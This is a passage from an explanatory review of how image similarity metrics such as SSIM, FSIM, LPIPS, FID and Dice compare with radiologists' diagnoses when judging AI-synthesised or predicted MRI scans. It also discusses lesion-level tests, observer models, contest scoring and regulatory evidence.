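Here S(x) is the local similarity at position x, and P(x) measures how distinct the feature at x is, using the higher value from the two images. Empty background has almost no features, so it contributes little to the average. An edge that exists in only one image gets a high weight, whether the model omitted it or added it. This weighting may explain part of FSIM's lead over SSIM.

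FSIM and VIF don't take disease into account either. FSIM gives a high weight to a sharp, normal fold of cortex and may give a low one to a faint, diffuse lesion. The two metrics also don't always outperform SSIM, which performed about as well as both in the motion study.

### The same scan for two diagnoses

Several members of the same group then asked whether a metric's agreement with radiologists depends on the diagnosis (Pryde, Rioux and colleagues, 2025, *Correlation of objective image quality metrics with radiologists' diagnostic confidence*). They scanned 16 patients with a confirmed or suspected stroke and two healthy volunteers on a 0.5-tesla scanner, whereas most hospitals use 1.5 or 3 tesla. They discarded increasing fractions of the FLAIR measurements to simulate scans up to 7 times faster, which gave seven versions of each person's scan.

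Three neuroradiologists read every version for two tasks. For the acute task, they reported whether the patient had just had a stroke. For the chronic task, they graded long-standing damage to the brain's small vessels on the Fazekas scale, from 0 (none) to 3 (large merged areas). They also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The table shows how strongly the metrics correlated with confidence.

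| Metric | Chronic damage | Acute stroke |
|---|---|---|
| VIF | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| FSIM | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| SSIM | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Noise quality measure | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Root mean squared error | −0.48 | −0.17 |

(The correlations for root mean squared error are negative because a lower error is better.)

Chronic damage appears as diffuse, low-contrast areas, which artefacts from acceleration can mask. Confidence in the grading fell significantly at acceleration factors of 3 and above, and SSIM fell too. A correlation of 0.50 leaves most of the variation unexplained. VIF did slightly better than SSIM, but the difference was not significant.

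For acute stroke, the neuroradiologists were right every time and almost always gave the top confidence score, even at 7 times acceleration. Because the scores barely varied, the correlation of 0.05 does not show that SSIM ranked the images wrongly. The readers' performance held steady because they also had diffusion-weighted images, which show a fresh stroke as a bright spot and which Pryde and colleagues had not altered.

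The acute result shows that a large drop in one image's SSIM may not affect the diagnosis if another image contains the key information. In a synthesised T1C scan, however, an error that barely changes SSIM could change the diagnosis.

The study was small, with only 18 participants. Each contributed six accelerated scans, so the 108 images used to calculate the correlations were not independent. Confidence is also only a proxy for accuracy. The chronic task had no correct answer to check against, and the readers chose the same Fazekas grade only 51% of the time.

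### Why the results differ

One reason is how many kinds of damage each experiment includes. Nearly any metric can rank images correctly when they differ only in the amount of noise, but ranking is harder when the images have different kinds of damage. In this example, radiologists find four noisy images and four blurred ones equally bad at each level, and the SSIM values follow the pattern in the benchmark by Dohmen and colleagues, where noise scored far lower than blur.

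| Radiologists' score | SSIM of the noisy image | SSIM of the blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

The rank correlation is 1 within each column but 0.49 across all eight images, because the worst blurred image has a higher SSIM than the best noisy one. Marchetto and colleagues tested only motion, and the fastMRI finalists all reconstructed the same incomplete measurements, while Mason and colleagues pooled five kinds of damage. Comparing two synthesis models is closer to Mason and colleagues' test, because one model can fail by blurring and the other by adding false texture.

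The range of quality matters as well. Suppose SSIM and the radiologists' scores have a correlation r over a wide set of images. If a researcher keeps only images whose SSIM values are spread k times as widely as in the full set, with k below 1, the correlation becomes

$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

provided that the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it.

| Spread of SSIM compared with the full set | Correlation |
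|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.72 |
| 25% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.20 |

In a test that runs from perfect images to useless ones, a metric can have a correlation of 0.90 with radiologists' ratings and still be close to worthless for choosing between two good models. Developers usually face that choice, because competing models often have nearly equal SSIM scores.

Disagreement between readers lowers the correlations too. If half the variation in a set of ratings is random, even a perfect metric can't correlate with them at more than about 0.71. Eichhorn and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of readers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and got values from 0.15 to 0.56. Averaging the ratings of several readers reduces the random variation. But unreliable ratings can't easily explain why SSIM ranked below other metrics in the study by Mason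 and colleagues, which compared all ten metrics with the same ratings.

What radiologists are asked may matter most when the scans are generated. An overall rating mainly reflects sharpness, noise and artefacts. On Marchetto and colleagues' scale, a clean image with a missing tumour could get a 5, because nothing in it looks wrong. If SSIM were also high, it would agree with the rating, but neither score would reflect the missing tumour. The fastMRI organisers avoided part of this problem by asking radiologists about disease and giving them the full scan.

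### Reader studies of generated scans

All of the studies so far used degraded or reconstructed images, in which convincing false lesions are rare. Their results are therefore only weak evidence of how well SSIM agrees with radiologists on synthesised and predicted scans.

A direct test of SSIM on synthesised scans would correlate each image's SSIM with radiologists' judgements of the same image against the real scan. Published reader studies tend to have other aims. *Synthesizing Contrast-Enhanced MR Images from Noncontrast MR Images Using Deep Learning* reports a high average SSIM and good average ratings, but these averages don't show whether radiologists rated the images with higher SSIM more highly. The single-reader prostate study by Maglalang Israel and colleagues is closer to a direct comparison, and in it the radiologist saw a difference that SSIM did not reflect.

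*Accelerating breast MRI acquisition with generative AI models* used a rating scale better suited to comparison with SSIM, though it studied accelerated scans. Two radiologists scored how well each generated image matched the original from 1 to 5. They had to mark down any deviation from the original, even one that did not look like an artefact. SSIM also measures how closely an image matches the original.

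No published study appears to have correlated SSIM with radiologists' judgements of predicted follow-up scans. The best available evidence comes from programs that measure volumes or diagnose dementia.

### Can radiologists tell that a scan is synthetic?

Some groups ask radiologists to sort real images from synthetic ones. If the radiologists do no better than guessing, the synthetic images look real. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026) used this test on scans of patients with pituitary adenomas, tumours of a hormone gland at the base of the brain. A GAN turned T2 images into three kinds of diffusion image, with an average SSIM between 0.926 and 0.958.

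Two neuroradiologists, each with at least ten years of experience, tried to distinguish 75 synthetic images from 75 real ones, with accuracies of 49% and 52%. Both called more than 80% of all the images real, and a reader who called every image real would score 50%. But they labeled about the same share of real and synthetic images as synthetic, roughly a fifth of each.

This is good evidence that the images looked real, but not that each one accurately showed its patient. If every synthetic image were replaced with a genuine scan of a different patient, the radiologists could do no better than guess, because all the images would be real, but each replacement would show the wrong person's tumour. SSIM would probably expose that swap, since it distinguishes well between individual brains. Neither test would reliably detect a small, realistic lesion added to or missing from a synthetic scan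 of the right brain.

GAN images are especially likely to pass a realism test, even when they show a false tumour, because GANs are trained to make images that look real.

*Aligning brain tumor imaging* used a somewhat stricter design. Its model turned T1 images into maps of how strongly water movement in the brain follows one direction, as it does along nerve fibres. Two radiologists judged whether each map was real, with the patient's T1 image beside it on the screen. The purpose was to find false features, and the T1 image let the radiologists notice anatomy that was not the patient's. They could still miss a false feature that fitted the T1 image, as one derived from that image probably would.

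The neuroradiologists in the pituitary study also rated image quality and their diagnostic confidence on four-point scales. Average quality was 2.96 for synthetic images and 3.12 for real ones. The paper calls the synthetic images noninferior because the P value was 0.051, but a difference that narrowly misses statistical significance does not show that the two sets of images are equally good. Confidence was 3.19 for synthetic images and 3.26 for real ones. High confidence does not show that a generated scan is accurate, since a realistic false lesion would make a radiologist more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

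In the study's one check against the patients themselves, surgeons recorded whether each tumour was soft or fibrous, and a program predicted this from the images. In 51 test patients, the AUC was 0.61 with the T2 image, 0.84 with the three synthetic images together and 0.86 with the three real ones. The kinds of synthetic image with a higher SSIM gave better predictions, with AUCs of 0.79, 0.77 and 0.70 from highest SSIM to lowest. This is mildly encouraging for SSIM, but it rests on only three kinds of image, and the AUCs have wide margins of error. All the tumours in the test were large or giant, so it is unknown whether the model would reproduce a small one.

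## Tests of whether a predicted scan supports the right diagnosis

The right test for a generated scan depends on what doctors will use it for. Some tests only replace SSIM with another similarity score. Others compare tumour outlines, lesion counts or radiologists' diagnoses. The tests closest to a diagnosis cost the most, and every test misses some errors.

### Other similarity scores

According to SynthRAD2025's *metrics ranking*, multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) usually has five levels and halves the resolution at each step. At the coarsest level, a lesion 10 pixels wide shrinks to less than one pixel, and an 11-pixel window spans 176 original pixels. MS-SSIM therefore responds more to broad differences. In the benchmark by Dohmen and colleagues, uneven brightness lowered MS-SSIM to 0.89 but ordinary SSIM only to 0.96.

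Like LPIPS, DISTS compares features from a neural network, but it gives texture more weight than exact position. The table gives median scores from the benchmark for these metrics and for complex-wavelet SSIM (CW-SSIM), the variant that tolerates small shifts. For LPIPS and DISTS, lower values mean more similar images.

| Distortion | SSIM | MS-SSIM | CW-SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
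| Part of one hemisphere mirrored onto the other | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Whole image moved | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Random noise | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Mirroring usually adds or removes a tumour, while moving the image leaves the anatomy correct. Yet the mirrored scan is closer to the original than the moved scan on all five scores.

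LPIPS, for which lower scores are better, does have an advantage when images don't line up exactly. Breger and colleagues scanned tissue slides with different numbers of focus points, and the scanner moved slightly between scans. For one slide, a blurred scan had a higher SSIM than a sharper one (0.91 against 0.80), but LPIPS ranked them correctly (0.33 against 0.10). In the ultrasound-to-MRI benchmark described earlier, images with lower LPIPS tended to give better tumour outlines (a correlation of −0.66), while images with higher SSIM tended to give worse ones (−0.64). But on one set of chest X-rays, LPIPS scored the version with poor contrast in the lungs as better.

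The benchmark by Dohmen and colleagues did not include two other scores, HaarPSI and visual information fidelity (VIF). HaarPSI compares differences between neighbouring blocks of pixels and gives more weight to places with strong structure. VIF agreed with radiologists better than SSIM did in the study by Mason and colleagues, but those images contained ordinary damage such as noise and blur. None of these formulas accounts for which pixels show disease, so a score that tracks overall image quality better may still fail to reveal a missing metastasis.

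### Outlining the tumour

Segmentation tests whether the tumour in the generated scan has the right position, size and shape. The usual score is Dice, which has trouble with small lesions. Suppose a model draws a square lesion perfectly but d pixels too far to one side. If the lesion is n pixels wide and d is smaller than n, then

$$\mathrm{Dice} = 1 - \frac{d}{n}$$

| Lesion width | Dice after a 1-pixel shift | Dice after a 3-pixel shift |
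|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 pixels | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 40 pixels | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A shift of 4 pixels reduces the smallest lesion's Dice to 0, the same as if the model had left the lesion out. A radiologist would still see the lesion and probably make the same diagnosis. In a predicted follow-up scan, such a shift can come from imperfect registration or a growing tumour that pushes tissue aside.

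The 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance (HD95) measures how far apart two lesion outlines are. It is the 95th percentile of the distances from each point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. A small lesion predicted 4 mm out of place and one predicted in the wrong hemisphere can both have a Dice of 0, but the second has a much larger HD95. HD95 is undefined when either scan contains no lesion.

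Dice can also hide a missing lesion if a program pools all tumour pixels in a scan. Say a patient has a tumour of 1,000 pixels and a metastasis of 20 pixels, and the model reproduces the tumour exactly but omits the metastasis. The pooled Dice is 2,000/2,020, or 0.99.

The choice of which structure to score matters just as much. In the outlining test by Gkotsis and colleagues, Dice for the whole tumour, including the swelling around it, was 0.875 without a contrast-enhanced (T1C) image and 0.878 with the real one. The other scans already show the swelling, so a useless generated T1C image could pass this test. The enhancing tumour is the structure to score, because the real T1C image made a much larger difference there.

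Results also depend on the outlining program. *Two-Stage Approach for Brain MR Image Synthesis* (2024) had no expert outlines for its validation patients. The team ran a program called FeTS on the real scans and treated those outlines as correct. They then compared them with the outlines FeTS produced from sets that included a synthesised scan. This measures whether FeTS produces similar outlines from both sets, so if it misses the same small lesion in both, the miss counts as agreement.

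Volume error is useful for assessing growth or shrinkage, but it doesn't account for position. If a model omits a 2 ml lesion and adds a false 2 ml lesion elsewhere, the total volume error is zero.

An inaccurate tumour volume can still help sort patients into groups. In *Deep learning-based synthetic contrast-enhanced breast mri for monitoring response to neoadjuvant therapy*, Sujichantararat, Biswas and colleagues (2026) used the change in tumour volume to predict how much cancer would remain after drug treatment. Early in treatment, the AUC was 0.84 with generated scans and 0.86 with real ones, even though the volumes were inconsistent between the two kinds of scan. This was a small pilot study.

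The glioma study by Gkotsis and colleagues shows that generated scans can be useful for one task and much less useful for another. A neural network used the scans to separate high-grade from low-grade tumours. Its AUC was 0.776 without a contrast-enhanced image, 0.822 with the real one and 0.824 with one from the diffusion model. But the diffusion model's images were little help in outlining the enhancing tumour. They seem to have preserved enough information to grade a tumour without showing accurately where it enhanced.

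### Counting the lesions

For many diagnoses, the first thing to check is whether the generated scan shows each real lesion. Researchers can mark the lesions in the real and generated scans and match them by a rule chosen in advance, such as pairing marks that overlap or lie within 5 mm of each other. Lesion sensitivity is the share of real lesions that have a match. Marks in the generated scan without a match are false lesions, usually reported as an average per scan.

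Take an invented test of two models on 50 patients, each with at least one lesion and 60 lesions in all.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean SSIM | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Lesions missed | 15 | 4 |
| Lesion sensitivity | 45/60 = 75% | 56/60 = 93% |
| Approximate 95% confidence interval | 63–84% | 84–97% |

Model A has the higher SSIM but misses nearly four times as many lesions as Model B. It shows only 45 real lesions among 50 patients, so at least five patients have predicted scans that show none of their lesions. Model B misses four lesions, but these could all be in patients whose predicted scans show another of their lesions.

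Model B is the better choice for finding disease, for instance to select patients who need a real contrast-enhanced scan. Missing a lesion is the more serious error here because the patient might not get the real scan, whereas a falsely predicted lesion would be corrected by it. Model A may be better for tasks that rely on healthy anatomy, such as aligning a patient's scans, if its higher SSIM comes from predicting healthy tissue more accurately. Missed lesions would matter less for those tasks.

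Radiotherapy planning is a harder case, because a false lesion could lead doctors to irradiate healthy tissue. Suppose Model A adds 2 false lesions across the 50 scans (0.04 per scan) and Model B adds 30 (0.6 per scan). Then 35% of the lesions in Model B's scans would be false. Model B could still help select patients for a real scan, but neither model would be safe as the only basis for treatment. The test would also need patients without lesions, to show how often each model makes a healthy brain look diseased.

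If a program marks the lesions, lowering its detection threshold makes it mark more real lesions and more false ones. A fair comparison therefore measures the two models' sensitivity at the same number of false lesions per scan.

Lesion-wise Dice measures both detection and outlining by averaging the Dice of the individual lesions, with a 0 for every missed or false lesion. In the example with the large tumour and the missing metastasis, the score falls from 0.99 to 0.50, which makes the omission obvious. However, a small lesion with a slightly shifted outline still scores badly.

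### Scores that need no reference scan

Some scores don't need a real scan of the same patient. The best known is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network trained on photographs extracts features from a set of real images and a set of generated ones, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

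Here μ is the mean of the features and Σ is their covariance, for the real set (r) and the generated set (g). A low FID means that the generated scans resemble real scans as a group, but the FID would be the same if every patient were given someone else's generated scan.

Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, tested FID and many similar scores by altering real brain scans in known ways and checking whether the scores changed. They also ran an outlining program on the altered scans. A second network, trained on outlines of known quality, then estimated the Dice score from the image and its outline alone.

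| Change to the real scans | Estimated Dice before | Estimated Dice after | Response of FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour edges blurred | 0.948 | 0.845 | Almost none |
| False brightness pattern inside the tumour | 0.948 | 0.881 | Almost none |
| 45% of scans replaced with copies of training scans | 0.907 | 0.909 | Improved |
| Rarest type of vessel anatomy removed | 0.907 | 0.904 | Improved |
| Contrast between grey and white matter distorted | 0.907 | 0.908 | Worsened |

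In the first two rows, nearly all the no-reference scores stayed almost the same, although the changes affected the tumour itself. In the third and fourth rows, FID gave better scores for copying and for the loss of a rare anatomy. The estimated Dice was better at detecting the tumour changes but barely changed in the last three rows, so neither kind of score detected every problem.

Deo and colleagues then tested images from three kinds of model. On vessel scans, the estimated Dice was 0.91 for a diffusion model, 0.86 for a variational autoencoder (which generates images from a compressed description) and 0.67 for a GAN. The GAN nevertheless did better than the autoencoder on several distance scores. On tumour scans, the diffusion model again had a higher estimated Dice than the GAN, at 0.78 compared with 0.56.

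The estimated Dice can be misleading for diagnosis because it may be high even when a model invents a tumour, if the tumour has a clear edge that the program can outline neatly. Deo and colleagues needed an estimate because their models generated brains that belonged to no particular patient. A predicted follow-up scan can be compared with the real one once the patient returns, so there is little reason to rely on an estimate.

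No-reference scores can still complement SSIM. Dohmen and colleagues found that no-reference measures of blurriness detected blur reliably, while SSIM was hardly sensitive to it. Other no-reference scores failed on MRI. BRISQUE, which comes from research on photographs, gave noisy scans better scores than the originals.

### How contests combine the scores

The BraTS brain tumour contests include a synthesis task called BraSyn. Each patient normally has T1, T1C, T2 and FLAIR images. The organisers withhold one, and the entrants' models have to generate it from the other three. According to *Multi-modal Contrastive Learning for Tumor-specific Missing Modality Synthesis* (2025), the organisers compute SSIM separately in the tumour and in healthy brain tissue, then run FeTS on the completed set of images and compute Dice for three tumour structures.

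This is a clear improvement on a single whole-image SSIM, because well-predicted healthy tissue can't hide a badly predicted tumour. The results can still be hard to interpret. *BraSyn 2023 challenge* (2024) reports a mean SSIM of 0.817 for the winning entry. Its median Dice was 0.72 for the enhancing tumour and 0.78 for the tumour core, but only 0.44 for the whole tumour, which was the easiest structure in the study by Gkotsis and colleagues. FLAIR and T2 show swelling best, so the low figure may be due to cases where one of those scans was missing. The organisers did not publish the breakdown that would confirm this.

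The segmentation algorithm also has to suit the disease. An organiser explained on the contest's platform, Synapse (2025), that the 2025 task covered three types of tumour and that each needed a different algorithm.

*The Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) Challenge* (2023) describes a related contest in which models fill a hole in a scan with healthy tissue. The organisers score the results with SSIM, PSNR and root mean squared error, but only where the hole covers tissue that was healthy in the original scan. They can't score the output where the tumour was, because they have no scan of the same brain without the tumour.

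MAMA-SYNTH, a contest for contrast-enhanced breast MRI, ranks every entry in four groups of tests (whole-image similarity, realism of the tumour region, classification and segmentation) and averages the ranks. A model that excels in only one group is unlikely to win, but averaging can hide a serious weakness. With five entries, a model ranked 1, 1, 2 and 5 averages 2.25 and beats one ranked 3, 3, 3 and 1, which averages 2.5, even though the higher-placed model could be the worst of the five at outlining tumours. Requiring a minimum score on each essential task would be safer for clinical use.

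### Observer models

Harrison Barrett and colleagues began developing a more formal approach in 1990. As Breger and colleagues summarise it, researchers must specify a task, an observer and a set of images. The task might be to decide whether a marked position contains a 5 mm metastasis. The images come from patients with and without one, and the researchers know which patients have one. The observer can be a radiologist or a formula that scores each image, with higher scores meaning a lesion is more likely.

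The detection score measures how well those numbers separate the two groups. Let m₁ be their average for images with a lesion, m₀ the average for images without one, and s their standard deviation within each group. If the numbers in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

$$d' = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{s}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the AUC refers to pairs of images, one with a lesion and one without.

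For a lesion of known shape on a flat background with independent noise, the best observer adds up the pixel values where the lesion would be. If the lesion covers n pixels with contrast c, and the noise has a standard deviation σ, then d′ = c√n/σ. A 4×4-pixel lesion with a contrast of 0.02 and noise of 0.04 gives a d′ of 2 and an AUC of 0.92. Halving the contrast at the same noise level lowers the AUC to 0.76, but could lower the mean SSIM of a 240×240-pixel slice by about 0.003 at most.

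Generated scans need a stricter version of this test. Models often remove noise, so a formula that only compares contrast with noise would score their scans too highly. Researchers should instead run the model on many patients with and without the lesion and apply the observer to the generated scans. The AUC will fall if the model omits lesions, which lowers the observer's scores for patients who have them, or invents lesions, which raises the scores for patients who don't.

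An ideal observer uses all the information in an image and knows how often each kind of image occurs in patients with and without the lesion. It can't detect the lesion more accurately from a generated T1C scan than from the T1, T2 and FLAIR scans used to generate it, because the model adds no new measurements. A radiologist might, since the generated scan may make a subtle pattern easier to see.

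Observer models can test thousands of images without a radiologist having to read them, but each result applies only to the task tested. For example, a prediction model that preserves 5 mm metastases may lose 2 mm ones. Researchers who insert artificial lesions must also make the same lesion look realistic in every input scan. An observer model that works on a uniform background may not match a radiologist's performance on real brain scans.

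### Comparing radiologists' diagnoses

The most direct test is a reader study in which radiologists make a diagnosis from the generated scan and, separately, from the real one. The correct diagnosis should come from an independent source, such as a biopsy, later scans or a panel with access to all the patient's images. Ideally, the same radiologists read both versions in random order, several weeks apart, so they don't remember the patient.

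*Deep Learning-Based Signal Amplification of T1-Weighted Single-Dose Images Improves Metastasis Detection* used this kind of design. Its software makes a scan taken with a normal dose of contrast agent look as if the patient had received a double dose. Four readers searched the scans of 30 people for metastases in two readings four weeks apart, and they detected metastases better with the altered images. These patients had received a contrast injection, so the result doesn't apply to models that work without one.

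When a generated scan is meant to replace a real one, researchers usually want to show that it is not much worse. Before the study, they set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy that doctors would accept. The generated scan passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference in accuracy stays within that margin.

For example, suppose the margin is 5 percentage points of sensitivity, and radiologists detect the disease in 92% of patients from real scans and 90% from generated ones. The table shows the result for two invented studies in which every patient has the disease.

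| Patients | Detected only on the real scan | Detected only on the generated scan | Difference, with 95% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 6 | −2 points (−5.9 to 1.9) | No | No |
| 800 | 40 | 24 | −2 points (−3.96 to −0.04) | Yes | Yes |

The smaller study finds no significant difference but can't rule out a loss of more than 5 points. The larger one shows that the generated scans are slightly worse, but that the loss is within the agreed limit. Such a study also needs patients without the disease and a margin for specificity, because readers could reach 100% sensitivity by calling every scan abnormal.

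Health Imaging's *Radiologists see potential to reduce GBCA administration with new synthetic MRI technique* describes a German study that used generated contrast-enhanced scans to judge whether glioblastomas, a fast-growing type of brain tumour, were responding to treatment. The assessments did not differ significantly from those based on real contrast-enhanced scans. This is encouraging because treatment response is clinically relevant, but the lack of a significant difference does not establish non-inferiority.

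Good ratings of image quality are even weaker evidence that a scan supports the right diagnosis. In *3D-QALAS synthetic MRI with Zero-DeepSub in children*, readers' ratings of post-contrast images did not differ significantly between synthetic and conventional scans, but sensitivity for abnormal enhancement was only 0.40 with the synthetic scans. Sensitivity was this low even though the software calculated its images from new measurements of the child, an advantage that most synthesis models lack.

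An average over all patients can hide a group for whom the scans fail. *Investigation of clinical applicability of deep learning-based virtual contrast-enhanced MRI* studied cancer of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose. The acceptance rate for generated images was 95.6% for early-stage tumours and 94.2% for advanced tumours with regular shapes, but only 68.4% for advanced tumours with complex shapes.

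Predicted follow-up scans need a different comparison because radiologists can already make a forecast from the last real scan, much as the no-change baseline does. They could first use that scan alone to forecast how the disease will change, then repeat the forecast some weeks later with the predicted scan beside it. Comparing both forecasts with the patient's real follow-up would show which was more accurate. If the predicted scans don't improve the forecasts, they have no diagnostic value for those readers, even if they closely resemble the real follow-ups.

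### How often these tests are done, and what regulators require

Dogra and colleagues concluded in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* that too few reader studies and too little external validation (tests on patients from other hospitals) were holding back synthetic post-contrast MRI. OC Academy reports that 61% of the reviewed studies used data from only one institution, so at most 39% can have included external validation. Only 29% shared their code. The review also found that accuracy inside tumours was markedly lower than the whole-brain scores suggested.

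External validation is feasible. In a prostate study described by AuntMinnie, Huang and colleagues generated contrast-enhanced scans and had three radiologists assess them. They tested their model on 104 examinations from their own data and on 143 and 76 from two external sets.

Like the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union requires clinical evidence for software that counts as a medical device. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, a clinical evaluation must support the purpose the manufacturer claims for the product. Evidence that software makes scans sharper would not by itself support a claim that its images can replace a contrast injection.

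Published evidence for approved products can be limited. Dohmen and colleagues noted in 2024 that recent validation studies of approved image-translation software relied heavily on similarity scores from phantoms, which are test objects with known contents. Phantoms can reveal distortion or blur, but not whether the software would erase an unexpected metastasis. Dohmen and colleagues also cite a review of clinical validation studies in which a median of four health professionals took part.
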